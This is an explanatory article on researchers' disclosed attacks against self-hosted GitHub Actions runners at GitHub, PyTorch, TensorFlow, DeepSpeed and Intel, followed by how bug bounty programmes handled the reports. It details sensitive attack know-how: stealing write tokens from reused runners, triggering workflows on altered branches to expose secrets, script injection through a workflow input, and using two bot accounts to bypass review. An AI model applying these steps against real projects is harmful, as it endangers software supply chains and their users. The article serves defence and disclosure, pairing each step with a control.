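Khan confirmed that the stolen token gave him write access to runner-images by using it to delete the logs. He also copied an administrator's password for vCenter, a program for managing large numbers of virtual machines, from temporary scripts on the macOS machine. GitHub used a vCenter server to run the private cloud where it built macOS images. Khan checked that he could reach the server's login page from the compromised machine but didn't log in, since he already had enough evidence for the report and didn't want to expose more of GitHub's data. The Linux and Windows builds used credentials for a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where GitHub saved the finished test images. Khan could also have tampered with the image builds while they ran.

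Khan didn't try to change an image that customers used. He inferred that an attacker could have done so from the repository's public workflows and logs. One workflow, when someone started it, approved a pull request with a personal access token and then merged it. The logs suggest that the token belonged to a GitHub employee. Somebody with the stolen write token could have altered a branch and then started that workflow. GitHub updated the images every week and the code changed quickly, so Khan thought a small alteration, such as a different download address in an installation script, would probably have gone unnoticed until it was in use. The altered image would then have run jobs for GitHub's customers and for users of Azure Pipelines, Microsoft's testing service.

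Several steps in this attack are uncertain. Khan didn't know whether GitHub made its production images from the builds he could tamper with, or whether the vCenter server was connected to the Macs that customers used. He also didn't know whether the employee's token worked on other repositories or could only approve pull requests in this one. GitHub may have had another check between the main branch and the finished images, but he concedes that only GitHub could say. The Critical rating shows that GitHub took the access seriously, but not whether a poisoned image would have reached customers.

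### Signs in the public logs

Khan could plan most of the attack by reading the public repository. The workflow files listed the runners' labels and the names of the secrets each build used, and the logs of past runs showed which machine had run each job and what permissions its token had.

The logs also suggested that the machines kept their state between jobs. The checkout step logs a message about cleaning the repository when it removes an old copy of the code. A fresh machine has no old copy, so the message normally means that the runner has done earlier jobs. Khan calls this sign nearly always accurate, with a rare exception for ephemeral runners that share a working folder. Ephemeral runners also usually have a random string in their names, while a non-ephemeral runner keeps the same name across jobs. Maintainers can use the same signs to check a donor's claim that a machine set up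 for them resets after each job.

In January 2023, Khan and two colleagues at Praetorian had released Gato, a free tool that automatically searches a repository's workflows and the logs of its past runs for self-hosted machines. They wrote it mainly to find out how much damage an attacker could do with a stolen personal access token, and added the search of public repositories as an extra. After the report to GitHub, Khan concluded that the weakness was widespread, and he and Stawinski began using Gato to look for other large projects that had it.

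## PyTorch: from a test machine to the credentials that publish releases

On August 9, 2023, less than three weeks after Khan's attack on runner-images, Khan and Stawinski reported to Meta that a typo fix had let them reach the credentials for publishing PyTorch. They began on self-hosted runners that kept their state between jobs, as Khan had at GitHub. They also used one stolen credential to obtain others, so this operation shows in more detail how an intruder can get from a test machine to a release. Stawinski published his account on January 11, 2024. The cloud security company Wiz lists the operation as responsible disclosure in *PyTorch GitHub misconfiguration* (2024).

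### What Marcus Young had already shown

Another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on one of PyTorch's runners earlier in 2023 and reported it. Young's attack proved that an outsider could take over a test machine, but not whether the outsider could get from that machine to anything PyTorch's users would install.

A job from a fork pull request gets a read-only token and no secrets, so an owner could reasonably have expected to lose only some computing time and perhaps have a machine damaged. Stawinski writes that owners often gave vague answers to reports of this kind because the consequences were vague. He and Khan therefore wanted to find out how much they could reach from a runner, and they used PyTorch to try methods they had been developing. Stawinski thinks PyTorch should have locked down its runners after Young's report.

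The torchtriton attack of December 2022 took a different route. Someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of a PyTorch dependency (The CyberWire, *PyTorch incident disclosed, assessed*), which required no access to PyTorch's machines. The attack affected only people who used the nightly test versions, according to Ducklin's *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year*.

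### Planning from public pages

PyTorch had more than 70 workflows and typically ran over ten of them an hour. Stawinski found sorting through them one of the hardest parts of the operation. Gato, a search tool Khan had helped write, found several non-ephemeral runners, and the researchers checked its findings against the logs. One runner was called "worker-rocm-amd-30". ROCm is AMD's software for programming its GPUs, so this was probably one of the machines where PyTorch tested its AMD version.

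The researchers also needed to know whether the approval gate would stop them. Outsiders can't see the setting, so the researchers checked past pull requests and found several from previous contributors whose tests had started without approval. PyTorch therefore seemed to use the default setting.

The researchers could see the names of the secrets in the workflow files, but not their values. The secrets included keys for uploading PyTorch to Amazon's cloud service AWS, personal access tokens for GitHub, and a token for Conda, a system for distributing Python packages. The researchers could then work out which workflows used the most valuable credentials and where those workflows ran.

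As at GitHub, all this required only permission to read a public repository.

### A typo fix and three machines

Stawinski and Khan submitted a fix for a typo in one of PyTorch's documentation files. When the maintainers merged it, the submitting account became a contributor, and the approval gate no longer applied to its pull requests.

Willison (2024) argued in a blog post, *14th January 2024*, that GitHub should make it clearer when approving a pull request also gives its author rights for the future. Khan and Stawinski wrote in their Black Hat slides, *Self Hosted GitHub Runners*, that "Becoming a Contributor is Not a Security Boundary". A project may still have good reasons to trust regular contributors more than newcomers, but one merged correction is weak evidence that somebody is a regular contributor.

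The second pull request contained an altered workflow that sent jobs to three of PyTorch's runners: a Linux machine with an Arm processor, an Intel machine labelled "benchmark", and a Windows machine. On each, the job installed a second copy of GitHub's runner program that the researchers controlled. Khan had used the same method at GitHub.

Stawinski then describes working on a runner called "jenkins-worker-rocm-amd-34", whose name doesn't match any of the three labels. He says the published workflow only approximates the one the researchers used, which may explain the mismatch. They confirmed that they could run commands on this machine and had full administrator rights. Throughout the operation, they took steps to keep the maintainers from noticing them.

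### Waiting for a token that could write

The researchers now controlled a machine, but their own jobs still had read-only tokens. To get more access, they needed a trusted PyTorch job to run on the same machine.

The public logs showed that a workflow called "periodic" had already run on that AMD machine with a GITHUB_TOKEN that had extensive write permissions, so the researchers could get such a token from a routine job. They waited for one that hadn't come from a pull request and copied its token from the settings file where the checkout step had saved it.

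Stawinski doesn't explain why the periodic tests had such broad permissions. One possible reason is that when GitHub made tokens read-only by default earlier that year, older projects such as PyTorch kept their existing default.

A stolen GITHUB_TOKEN stops working when its job ends. GitHub currently lets a job on a self-hosted runner last up to five days and its token up to 24 hours. On a GitHub-hosted runner, the limit for both is six hours. Even a short job may give an attacker enough time, because GitHub warns that an automated attack can use a stolen token within a fraction of a second. Stawinski and Khan didn't worry about tokens expiring, because PyTorch ran so many workflows that they could always steal another.

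To show what the token could do, the researchers added Stawinski's name to the title of PyTorch's 2.0.1 release on GitHub. An attacker with the same permission could have attached a malicious file to the release, described it as a ready-made copy of PyTorch, and added instructions for installing it. The researchers didn't upload such a file. It would have endangered people who downloaded PyTorch from that page, but not those who installed it from PyPI, because attaching a file to a GitHub release doesn't change the package on PyPI.

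### How they reached secrets used on another machine

The researchers were most interested in two personal access tokens in a workflow called "weekly". That workflow ran on a GitHub-hosted runner, so an intruder on PyTorch's own machines would never have seen the tokens.

GitHub decides which secrets to give a job based on its workflow and repository, regardless of the branch unless the project adds further rules. Someone who can start a workflow and change the code it runs can therefore read its secrets, wherever the job runs. The stolen GITHUB_TOKEN let the researchers do both. They could create a branch because the token had write access to the repository's contents, and its write access to Actions let them start a workflow on request and choose which branch's files it would use.

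They couldn't have started the workflow with that token a year earlier. GitHub used to ignore every event caused with a GITHUB_TOKEN, so that workflows couldn't trigger each other in an endless loop. In September 2022, it made an exception for workflow_dispatch, which starts a workflow on request, and the similar repository_dispatch. GitHub reasoned that customers make these requests explicitly and are unlikely to create a loop with them.

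The exception also had a security benefit. On September 8, 2022, the WordPress developer desrosj replaced a personal access token in the project's tests with a GITHUB_TOKEN because of the change, noting that personal access tokens are tied to an individual user (*Changeset 54108*, 2022). Projects had one less reason to store personal access tokens, but an intruder with a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN had a new way to reach the ones that remained.

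Nobody can use a GITHUB_TOKEN to change workflow files, so the researchers couldn't rewrite "weekly". But "weekly" called a second workflow, which ran a helper script stored outside the protected workflow directory. GitHub treats such a script like any other file in the repository, so the restriction didn't apply to it, even though the job executed whatever the script contained.

The researchers took another GITHUB_TOKEN from a running job, made their own branch of PyTorch, and added code to the helper script on that branch. They then started the "weekly" workflow there. The workflow file hadn't changed, so GitHub gave the job both tokens, and the job ran the altered script.

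The researchers' code encrypted the tokens and printed the result in the job's log. Anyone could read the log, but only the researchers had the key to decrypt the tokens. GitHub normally hides secrets that appear in logs, but in its documentation it describes this as a precaution against accidents that "is not a true security boundary".

The job ran on a clean GitHub-hosted machine, which protects against files and programs left by earlier jobs. The tokens were still exposed because the hostile code came from the branch that the job was meant to run.

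Khan and Stawinski call this kind of step "pipeline privilege escalation". At GitHub in July, Khan had concluded that he could steal the GitHub employee's token by a similar method, script injection, but he didn't try it. At PyTorch, the researchers completed the step and obtained working tokens.

### Two tokens and more than 93 repositories

The GITHUB_TOKENs that the researchers had taken worked only in PyTorch's main repository. The two personal access tokens, which belonged to automated accounts called pytorchbot and pytorchupdatebot, had no such limit. Using Gato, the researchers found that these two tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, including many private ones, and administrator rights over several. Stawinski doesn't say in how many of the others the researchers could have changed code, so the total is only a rough guide to the damage they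 could have done.

GitHub now tells projects never to use a "classic" personal access token in a workflow. For workflows that need several repositories, it prefers deploy keys, each of which gives access to a single repository. Its next choice is a GitHub App, an automated identity that a project can install on chosen repositories with limited permissions. If a project must use a personal access token, GitHub recommends the newer fine-grained kind, created on a separate account that can access only the repositories the workflow needs.

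Stawinski writes that personal access tokens often have more access than they need. Khan and Stawinski later gathered some evidence of this in two of Intel's GitHub organisations, where 32% of the active tokens had ten or more types of permission. They also found that 79% of the active tokens had no expiry date, so a stolen one would work until somebody noticed the theft and cancelled it. Intel may not be typical of other companies.

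An attacker with the PyTorch tokens could have avoided the main repository. SecurityWeek quotes Stawinski's suggestion that a stealthier attacker would add malicious code to one of the organisation's other repositories that PyTorch uses. Fewer people watched those repositories, and reviewers were less likely to examine changes closely. The researchers report checking the tokens' access, but not changing any code in these other repositories.

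### Two bots and one protected branch

PyTorch protected its main branch, so an attacker couldn't necessarily push code directly to it. GitHub's branch protection lets a project require a pull request and an approval before a change is merged. GitHub doesn't count an author's approval of their own pull request, so an attacker with one account's stolen token would still need someone else to approve the change.

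The researchers had tokens for two bot accounts, pytorchbot and pytorchupdatebot. They could have used pytorchbot to create a branch and propose a change, then approved it as pytorchupdatebot. Stawinski believed they could then have prompted a third bot, pytorchmergebot, which handled merges, to merge the change. The record would have shown different accounts writing and approving the code, although the same people controlled both.

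Review by a second account protects a project only if the two accounts are independent. At PyTorch, anyone who could read the secrets of "weekly" could act as both bots. This arrangement probably had an ordinary purpose. The name of the second workflow that "weekly" called referred to updating commit hashes, which identify exact versions of code. One bot may have proposed these updates and the other approved them so that routine changes didn't have to wait for a person, which would explain why a single workflow needed both tokens.

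Stawinski and Khan didn't try to merge anything, relying instead on earlier PyTorch pull requests that suggested the bots could work together in this way. In January 2024, Stawinski wrote that an attacker could "likely" add code to the main branch. That August, in *Grand Theft Actions*, Praetorian's summary of a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, they stated without qualification that they could contribute code directly to the branch.

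The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Past merges by bots are good evidence that the route existed, but PyTorch may have limited what the bots could approve, for example to certain files. Only an attempt would have settled this, but it would have put the researchers' code into a library that many companies use, and their other results had already shown a serious weakness.

### Keys to the release storage

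To check that the theft of the GitHub tokens wasn't a fluke, the researchers used a similar method to take a set of AWS keys. The keys belonged to an AWS user also called pytorchbot, which had permission to upload PyTorch releases to Amazon's cloud storage. After confirming whose keys they were, the researchers listed the files in a storage area named "pytorch", found production releases there, and confirmed that they had write access. They don't report replacing any of the releases.

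An attacker with these keys would no longer have needed access to GitHub. Branch protection governs changes to the source code, but someone who can write to the release storage may be able to replace a finished file without changing the code in the repository. Even a full review of the main branch wouldn't have revealed the replacement.

The write access was real, but it is less certain how many people such a file would have reached. That would have depended on which download sources used the copies on AWS and whether anything checked the files before people installed them. Stawinski wrote that he and Khan still didn't know which sources used those copies.

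The workflows used other AWS keys and GitHub tokens that the researchers could have tried to obtain. They decided they had enough evidence and wanted to report the weakness before somebody else exploited it. Meta told them in October that it considered the problem mitigated, which they disputed.

### A control for each link

Each step depended on a permission or setting that the project could have changed. The table lists one control for each step and a risk that would have remained with that control in place.

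| Link in the attack | Control that would have broken it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finding machines that keep their state | Ephemeral runners | A hostile job can attack the network while it runs |
| Becoming a contributor with a typo fix | Approval for all external contributors | A reviewer may miss hostile code |
| Choosing machines in an edited workflow | Runner groups reserved for approved workflows | An approved workflow may still run an outsider's code |
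| Taking a write token from a later job | Read-only tokens for all jobs on those machines | The jobs may use other secrets |
| Running "weekly" on an altered branch | A deployment environment open only to the main branch | Hostile code may already be on the main branch |
| Moving from one repository to more than 93 | Tokens limited to the repositories each chore needs | A thief can still damage those repositories |
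| Using one bot to approve another's change | Required approval from a named person | An attacker may take over that person's account |
| Uploading files with stolen AWS keys | Temporary AWS credentials for approved release jobs only | An attacker may compromise a release job |

The deployment environment in the fifth row is a GitHub feature that lets a project store a token and allow only jobs from its default branch to use it. The researchers could still have started "weekly" on their own branch, but GitHub would have refused to give that job the tokens. This restriction would have been easy to add for a scheduled workflow, because GitHub already runs those from the default branch. Requiring a person to approve every use would have been stricter, but someone would then have had to approve an automatic job each week.

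The last row relies on OpenID Connect, which GitHub Actions already supported in 2022. Each job sends AWS a signed statement of which repository and branch it comes from, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent AWS key with GitHub. AWS checks the statement against the project's rules and, if it matches, issues credentials that soon expire. If the rules had allowed only the official release branch, AWS would not have issued credentials to a job from the researchers' branch.

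The controls in the first four rows protect the machines and the tokens that pass through them. Those in the last four would also help if an attacker got write access in some other way, such as by stealing a maintainer's password, so even a project with clean runners has a reason to limit its bots' tokens. Khan writes that he and Stawinski later refined ways to attack ephemeral runners too.

In their slides, Khan and Stawinski reduce the weakness to three gaps that are easy to excuse separately: a public repository has a non-ephemeral runner, the approval gate is at its default setting, and a token or secret has more power than its job needs. Someone who reviews only the runner may see a test machine that handles no release credentials, while someone who reviews only the "weekly" workflow may see one that runs safely on GitHub's own hardware. To find the attack, either reviewer would have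 to ask what a token from one job could do to the other job.

Khan and Stawinski also advise projects to keep testing separate from publishing. At PyTorch, this could have meant moving the publishing workflows and their secrets to another repository. A GITHUB_TOKEN from a test could not then have started those workflows, because it works only in the repository that issued it. The two bots' tokens would also have needed limits, since an attacker who obtained them could otherwise have used them to reach the other repository.

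Like Khan, Stawinski recommended requiring approval for every outside contributor. PyTorch, which had about 3,500 contributors, added other protections instead. Its *SECURITY.md* now includes a section on security principles for its testing and release systems.

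## TensorFlow and DeepSpeed: the same weakness at Google and Microsoft

Khan and Stawinski reported a similar weakness in TensorFlow to Google on August 1, 2023, eight days before they reported PyTorch's to Meta. This time they worked out from public pages how an outsider could reach TensorFlow's releases, but didn't attempt an attack because so many people use TensorFlow and it might have disrupted Google's systems. They did get into one of the machines used by DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for making neural network training more efficient. That machine was valuable to an attacker mainly because it was on Microsoft's internal network.

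### Reading the machine from outside

Gato, the search tool that Khan helped write, flagged TensorFlow as possibly vulnerable after finding a self-hosted runner, according to Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack*. The runner tested TensorFlow on ARM64, the 64-bit Arm processors in some cloud servers, as part of a recent partnership. *Announcing TensorFlow Official Build Collaborators* (Dinyari, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) explained that Google was working with AWS, Arm and Linaro, an Arm software engineering company, on official TensorFlow builds for these servers.

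TensorFlow's workflow file for routine tests, *ARM CI* (2022), used the pull_request trigger and sent its jobs to a runner labeled "self-hosted", "linux" and "ARM64". TensorFlow was therefore already running outsiders' code on the machine that interested the researchers, whereas at GitHub, Khan had to edit the labels in a workflow to get his job onto the right machine.

They still had to find out whether the machine kept its state between jobs. They saw in the logs that several workflows had run on a runner called "runner6", but this was weak evidence because an owner can give a fresh machine an old name. Stronger evidence was that each job began by stopping any running containers and deleting old files from the working folder, which would be pointless on a fresh machine. An intruder's program outside those containers and that folder would have survived the clean-up. The command that deleted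 the files was also set to run with administrator rights, which suggests that any job on the machine could get them.

To learn how TensorFlow had set its approval gate, the researchers looked through old pull requests, as they later did at PyTorch. They found several from previous contributors whose tests had started without approval, including number 61443, which had started the Arm tests. A single case could be misleading, because the contributor might belong to the organisation, whose members can hide their membership on GitHub and don't need approval under any setting. Several cases make it much more likely that TensorFlow used the default setting, which requires approval only for first-time contributors. TensorFlow had more than 3,400 contributors at the time, and anyone could become one by correcting a typo.

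The remaining question was whether a more powerful token ever passed through the machine. TensorFlow's *ARM CI Extended C++* (2022) describes a job that ran on the same kind of runner at 2 a.m. UTC every night. The file set no permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN, so the job received the repository's default permissions. Outsiders can't look those up, but the job's log showed that its token had extensive write access. The job only built TensorFlow and ran its C++ tests, so it didn't need that access.

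### False files on the release page

The simplest attack would have been the one the researchers demonstrated on PyTorch a few days later. An intruder on the Arm machine could have waited for the nightly C++ job, copied its token, and used it to add a malicious file to TensorFlow's release page on GitHub. Praetorian says an attacker might also have been able to overwrite the source code files already on the page, depending on how TensorFlow had attached them.

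If the token expired before the intruder finished, they could have taken another from the next night's job. As at PyTorch, a file on the release page wouldn't have reached people who installed from PyPI.

### The key to the Arm package

TensorFlow also published software from this kind of machine. According to TensorFlow's *ARM CD* (2022), a job built the Arm package every day at 8 a.m. UTC and whenever the maintainers tagged a new version. It then uploaded the result to PyPI with a secret called AWS_PYPI_ACCOUNT_TOKEN. Because the upload ran on the self-hosted runner, an intruder there could have copied this secret from the runner's memory or from the list of running programs, regardless of the GITHUB_TOKEN's permissions.

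The runner was one of only a handful in its group, and the workflow started four jobs each night, one for each supported version of Python. If an intruder controlled one machine in a group of five, and GitHub sent the four jobs to different machines at random, the intruder's machine would have had an 80% chance of receiving a job on any given night and a 96% chance over two nights. An intruder could also have taken over the whole group with a single pull request.

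The job uploaded tensorflow_cpu_aws and a nightly version of it, which contained builds for Arm servers running Linux. It didn't upload the main package, tensorflow, so Praetorian's description of the result as a compromise of TensorFlow's releases on PyPI needs some qualification.

Few people would have chosen to install a package called tensorflow-cpu-aws, but many received it anyway. Since version 2.10, anyone who installed TensorFlow on an Arm server with the ordinary command had automatically received the partners' build, a change that Dinyari and colleagues said "happens transparently". A July bug report, OpenAnolis' *arm架构上安装tensorflow失败,x86架构可以安装成功* (2023), shows that TensorFlow 2.13.0 listed tensorflow-cpu-aws as a requirement on an Arm machine. A malicious upload could therefore have reached people who had never heard of the package, as long as they used Linux on Arm. Users with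 Intel or AMD processors would have been safe unless the stolen token also worked for other packages. PyPI can restrict a token to one package, but outsiders can't see whether TensorFlow's partners had done so.

The intruder might not have needed the token, because the same machine built and uploaded the package. A hidden program could have altered the build and let the official job publish the result.

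TensorFlow has since stopped using the separate package, whose last version was 2.15.1. TensorFlow's *Release 2.16.1* announced that the Arm builds would appear under the main package's name. This is simpler for users, but it removes a safeguard, because whoever uploads the Arm builds now needs a credential for the main package.

### A text box that ran commands

A third route led to a personal access token that no job on the Arm machines used. The token belonged to an automated account, tensorflow-jenkins, and TensorFlow had stored it as a secret named JENKINS_TOKEN.

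The token appeared in TensorFlow's *Release Branch Cherrypick* (2022), a workflow for copying a fix from the main branch to an older release. A maintainer started it by hand on GitHub's website and entered the release branch and the commit's identifier in two text boxes. The workflow then copied the commit on a GitHub-hosted runner and used the bot's token to open a pull request with the result.

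The workflow inserted the text from the second box directly into a shell command, so anyone who typed a command there instead of a commit identifier could have made the runner execute it. This is script injection, but only people with write access to the repository could start the workflow, so its developers had little reason to distrust the input.

An intruder on the Arm machine could have used a stolen GITHUB_TOKEN with write access to Actions to start the workflow through GitHub's API and fill in both boxes. The injected command would have run in the same job as the later step that used the bot's token, so it could have taken the token from the runner's memory. The researchers started PyTorch's "weekly" workflow the same way, but at TensorFlow an attacker wouldn't have needed to change any files first.

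The bot must have been able to open pull requests in TensorFlow's main repository. It is unknown what else its token could do, because only someone who held the token could have tested it against other repositories.

### Where branch protection stopped

An attacker could have used the stolen GITHUB_TOKEN to push code to the TensorFlow repository, but TensorFlow had protected its default branches. Praetorian concluded that the attacker would have had to add the code to somebody's unfinished feature branch and hope that the maintainers merged it without noticing. Reviewers couldn't have relied on the commit's author name, because Git lets people enter any name.

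Branch protection therefore made it hard to put hostile code into TensorFlow's source, but it didn't prevent the three outcomes above, because none of them required changing a protected branch. The release page accepts files that don't come from the source code, PyPI accepts any package uploaded with a valid token, and the cherry-pick workflow would have run an attacker's command from an unchanged file.

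### Google's two repairs

Google accepted the report on August 14 and classified it as a critical supply chain compromise. That month, TensorFlow began requiring approval for every pull request from a fork, including those from previous contributors. It also made the GITHUB_TOKEN read-only in workflows that used self-hosted runners. Google didn't mark the report as fixed until December 20, but by then it only had the last of its internal tickets to close.

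| Outcome | Approval for every fork pull request | Read-only GITHUB_TOKEN |
|---|---|---|
| False files on the GitHub release page | Blocked unless a maintainer approves hostile code | Blocked |
| Theft of the PyPI upload token | Blocked unless a maintainer approves hostile code | No effect |
| Tampering with the Arm package during the build | Blocked unless a maintainer approves hostile code | No effect |
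| Theft of the bot's personal access token | Blocked unless a maintainer approves hostile code | Blocked, because the token can't start the workflow |

Praetorian wrote that the repairs would limit the damage from a compromised runner because the GITHUB_TOKEN could no longer write. That is true, but it leaves out the PyPI token. In the 2.15 release branch files shown in TensorFlow's *Removing GitHub workflows from old release branch*, the Arm release job had a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN but still uploaded to PyPI from a self-hosted runner. Of the two repairs, only the approval gate helped protect that job. TensorFlow could have added another barrier by building the package on the Arm machine and uploading it from a separate job on a GitHub-hosted runner, although this wouldn't have prevented tampering with the build.

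On the same branch, the cherry-pick workflow still pasted its input into a shell command. The read-only tokens kept intruders on the Arm machines from starting it, but anyone who stole a write token elsewhere could still have used it. The clean-up steps also remained, so TensorFlow was probably still reusing its machines. Praetorian recommends ephemeral runners, and runner groups that accept only workflows from a protected branch.

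TensorFlow later removed the pull_request trigger from its Arm tests, so they ran only after a change had reached the main branch or a release branch. This wouldn't keep a determined outsider off the machine, because a fork pull request can include a new workflow with the trigger put back. But it does make review easier. Any approved pull request could run its code on the Arm machine before the change, but afterwards it also had to modify the workflow files, which a reviewer can spot quickly.

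Fixing a workflow file on the main branch doesn't change the copies on other branches, and an intruder with a write token might still be able to run those copies. TensorFlow eventually deleted the workflow files from at least two old release branches, 2.13 and 2.15.

### DeepSpeed and Microsoft's internal network

Khan and Stawinski presented DeepSpeed at the Black Hat conference in August 2024 as an example of how easy these attacks are. In *BlackHat 2024 and DEF CON 32 Preview*, Khan (2024) stressed that they did the research for their talks independently of their employers.

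Khan and Stawinski write in their slides that they became contributors to DeepSpeed, forked the repository, added a malicious workflow, and submitted it as a pull request. The workflow gave them control of a self-hosted runner connected to Microsoft's Active Directory.

Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, computers and access rights. An ordinary account can usually look up many of the organisation's users, groups and computers. An intruder who controls a program running under such an account can search for other machines that accept that account, or for groups that have more rights than they should. Moving from one machine to another in this way is called lateral movement, and it is a routine part of the simulated attacks that companies commission to test their defences.

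TensorFlow's problem was the credentials that GitHub sent to the runner, whereas DeepSpeed's was the network that the runner could reach. Read-only tokens wouldn't have helped DeepSpeed, and neither would removing every secret from the repository. An ephemeral runner would only have limited how long an intruder had access. The most direct remedy is to put the runner on a separate network that reaches only what the tests need. Khan and Stawinski also advise companies not to share runners between public and private repositories. A runner that serves private projects often needs access to internal systems, and sharing it gives that access to strangers' code.

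The slides show that the researchers got a foothold inside the network, which is a narrower claim than the case's title, "Breaching Microsoft's Perimeter", might suggest. The researchers say the foothold "opens the door to" lateral movement, and they list movement with a developer's privileges as the last step of the attack, but they don't identify a second machine or any internal data that they reached. They also don't say what hardware the runner had or whose account it used. They say the owners had fixed all the weaknesses in the talk, but they don't describe what Microsoft changed.

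Khan and Stawinski blame a wider trend in machine learning, where many public projects need self-hosted runners for their computing power and engineers under pressure to move fast neglect security. The projects' own reports support the claim about computing power. The only evidence in the slides for the claim about neglect is the researchers' own cases, which they found by looking for vulnerable projects. TensorFlow doesn't fit this trend perfectly, since its self-hosted machines tested a CPU version and were needed for their type of processor rather than for computing power.

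### An approved address at Intel

Separating a runner from the internal network doesn't remove every advantage it gives an attacker. In June 2024, Khan used a pwn request against a public Intel repository to steal an employee's personal access token. The token gave access to private Intel organisations on GitHub. It also let Khan approve workflows from pull requests without a reviewer's help, and so run code on one of Intel's non-ephemeral runners.

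Intel had put that runner in a DMZ, a part of a company's network separate from its internal systems. But the runner connected to the internet from an address on Intel's list of approved addresses. Such a list makes a stolen token less useful by refusing connections from other addresses. Khan could get past this restriction by connecting from the runner, and could then use the token to search Intel's private repositories.

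He found a repository where every employee had write access and the protection rules exempted branches whose names followed a certain pattern. One of its secrets was the token of an automated account that administered Intel's whole GitHub enterprise, which gave him administrator rights over 16,321 repositories in a single restricted organisation. The attack also depended on tokens with too much access, but it shows that a company has to check both which internal machines a runner can contact and which other systems trust the runner's address.

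### What an untested route can prove

Google accepted the TensorFlow report, and Praetorian writes that Google's security team fully understood the risk even though nobody had exploited it. Google's acceptance also supports the report's findings. The researchers had only inferred the approval setting and the reuse of the machines, but Google could check both directly, along with the tokens, and could have rejected the report if either inference had been wrong.

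The public files and logs showed which jobs ran on the Arm machines, what one job's GITHUB_TOKEN could do, and where TensorFlow used its PyPI token. They couldn't show whether Google would have noticed an intruder before the next nightly build, or what the PyPI and bot tokens could access. At PyTorch, the researchers learned what the two bots' tokens could access only after stealing them.

A runner's network access is especially hard to judge from outside. Praetorian notes that logs rarely show what else a runner can reach, and the researchers didn't establish whether TensorFlow's machines had access to Google's internal network or to a cloud account. At DeepSpeed, they ran code on the machine and could see that it belonged to Microsoft's directory, but they showed only that an intruder could start exploring the network, not how far the intruder would get. A runner's owner can find out much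 of this without an attack by checking which accounts, systems and addresses the machine can use.

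## How bug bounty programmes handled the reports

Khan and Stawinski reported their findings through bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for privately reporting security flaws. A programme's staff first triage each report, checking whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Engineers then fix the flaw, and the company decides on an award. The reports below all concerned self-hosted runners that outsiders could reach, but the owners handled them very differently. A dash marks a detail missing from Khan and Stawinski's accounts.

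| Report | Reported | First repair | Closed | Award | Access demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's runner-images | July 22, 2023 | July 25, 2023 | November 14, 2023 | $20,000 | A token with write access and an internal server's administrator password |
| PyTorch, by Marcus Young | Earlier in 2023 than the next report | – | – | $10,000 | Commands on one runner |
| PyTorch, by Khan and Stawinski | August 9, 2023 | By October 16, 2023, according to Meta | Award paid December 15, 2023 | $5,000, plus 10% for the delay | Tokens for more than 93 repositories and write access to stored releases |
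| TensorFlow | August 1, 2023 | August 2023 | December 20, 2023 | Amount – ("supply chain compromise", standard tier) | None, by choice |
| DeepSpeed | – | – | Fixed by August 2024 | – | Control of a runner on Microsoft's internal network |

GitHub and Meta took similar times to pay the researchers, at 115 and 128 days. But GitHub started repairs three days after the report, while Meta told the researchers nothing about a repair for 68 days. Google paid fastest, after 21 days, but took the longest to close its file, at 141 days. The closing date matters least to a project's users, who are safer as soon as the first effective repair is in place.

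### Four months of messages about PyTorch

Meta sent the PyTorch report to a product team the day after it arrived. The researchers asked for news on September 8, and four days later Meta replied that it had none. On October 16, Meta wrote that it considered the issue mitigated and invited the researchers to say if they disagreed. They replied the same day that they did. They asked for news again on November 1, and nearly three weeks later Meta answered that it had contacted a team member for an update.

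On December 7, the researchers sent what Stawinski calls a strongly worded message about the disclosure process and the slow repair. Meta replied that day that the flaw was mitigated and that the delay concerned the bounty. After several more messages, Meta paid the award on December 15, with the extra 10% because the payment was late. It also described the repairs made after the original report and offered a call to discuss them, which the researchers declined. SecurityWeek reports the award as $5,000, without the extra 10%.

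Meta's position was that it had dealt with the danger by mid-October and then paid late. The researchers complained that Meta answered slowly and that the fixes were "questionable". The dates in Stawinski's timeline support the complaint about slowness. His evidence that the fixes were questionable is weaker, because he also writes that he and Khan hadn't studied PyTorch's new setup enough to give an opinion on it. They knew that PyTorch hadn't adopted the approval rule they recommended, but that doesn't show that the runners were still exposed.

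### Why these reports are hard to judge

Bounty programmes developed around flaws in software that people can download. In the published rules for its open-source programme, Google asks for the affected version, a proof of concept that staff can build against recent code, and a crash dump if there is one. An engineer can use these to reproduce the fault on another computer. TensorFlow's weakness had no affected version because it lay in an approval setting, a reused machine and the permissions of a nightly job, none of which came with the downloadable source code.

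The serious harm also comes several steps after the first command runs on a test machine. If a triager thinks each of five steps has an 80% chance of working, and the steps are independent, the whole chain has about a 33% chance. Often an outsider can remove that doubt only by carrying out the attack.

Some researchers have concluded that they must carry out the attack. Praetorian describes how an earlier report to Microsoft convinced one of its researchers that only stolen secrets would prove the impact beyond dispute. The researcher then set out to steal Azure credentials from Microsoft's confidential-sidecar-containers project with a pwn request.

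Google accepted the TensorFlow report without such proof, and its rules help explain why. The panel that sets rewards considers the most dangerous attack it can think of, and raises the score if that attack is worse than the one the researcher found. The rules also allow a lower reward when a flaw depends on other, hypothetical bugs. A researcher who stops before demonstrating the full attack therefore relies on the panel to accept that the remaining steps would work.

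In 2026, GitHub asked for short reports with steps to reproduce the flaw, supporting evidence and a statement of what an attacker can actually achieve. It complained that "multi-page theoretical narratives" slow its staff down. This is a sensible response to the many poor reports that people now generate with AI. But when a researcher chooses not to run an attack, an honest report of it must be partly theoretical, and a report on an attack chain like TensorFlow's won't be short.

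### How far a researcher may go

Under Google's rules, researchers must test locally where possible, break no law, and not "disrupt or compromise any data that is not your own". On a plain reading, copying a token from another organisation's test machine breaks the last rule. Khan and Stawinski could hardly have repeated their PyTorch operation on TensorFlow without breaking these rules.

Permission also depends on who owns the machine. Google states that it can't authorise research on assets that belong to other companies, such as the services it uses to build its software. GitHub, in a review of its programme's first five years, promised researchers "full legal protection", but a company can give up only its own right to complain. This matters for machine learning projects because other organisations lend them much of their hardware. A project that invites researchers to test its workflows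 can't, by itself, authorise them to break into a chip maker's data centre or a university's network.

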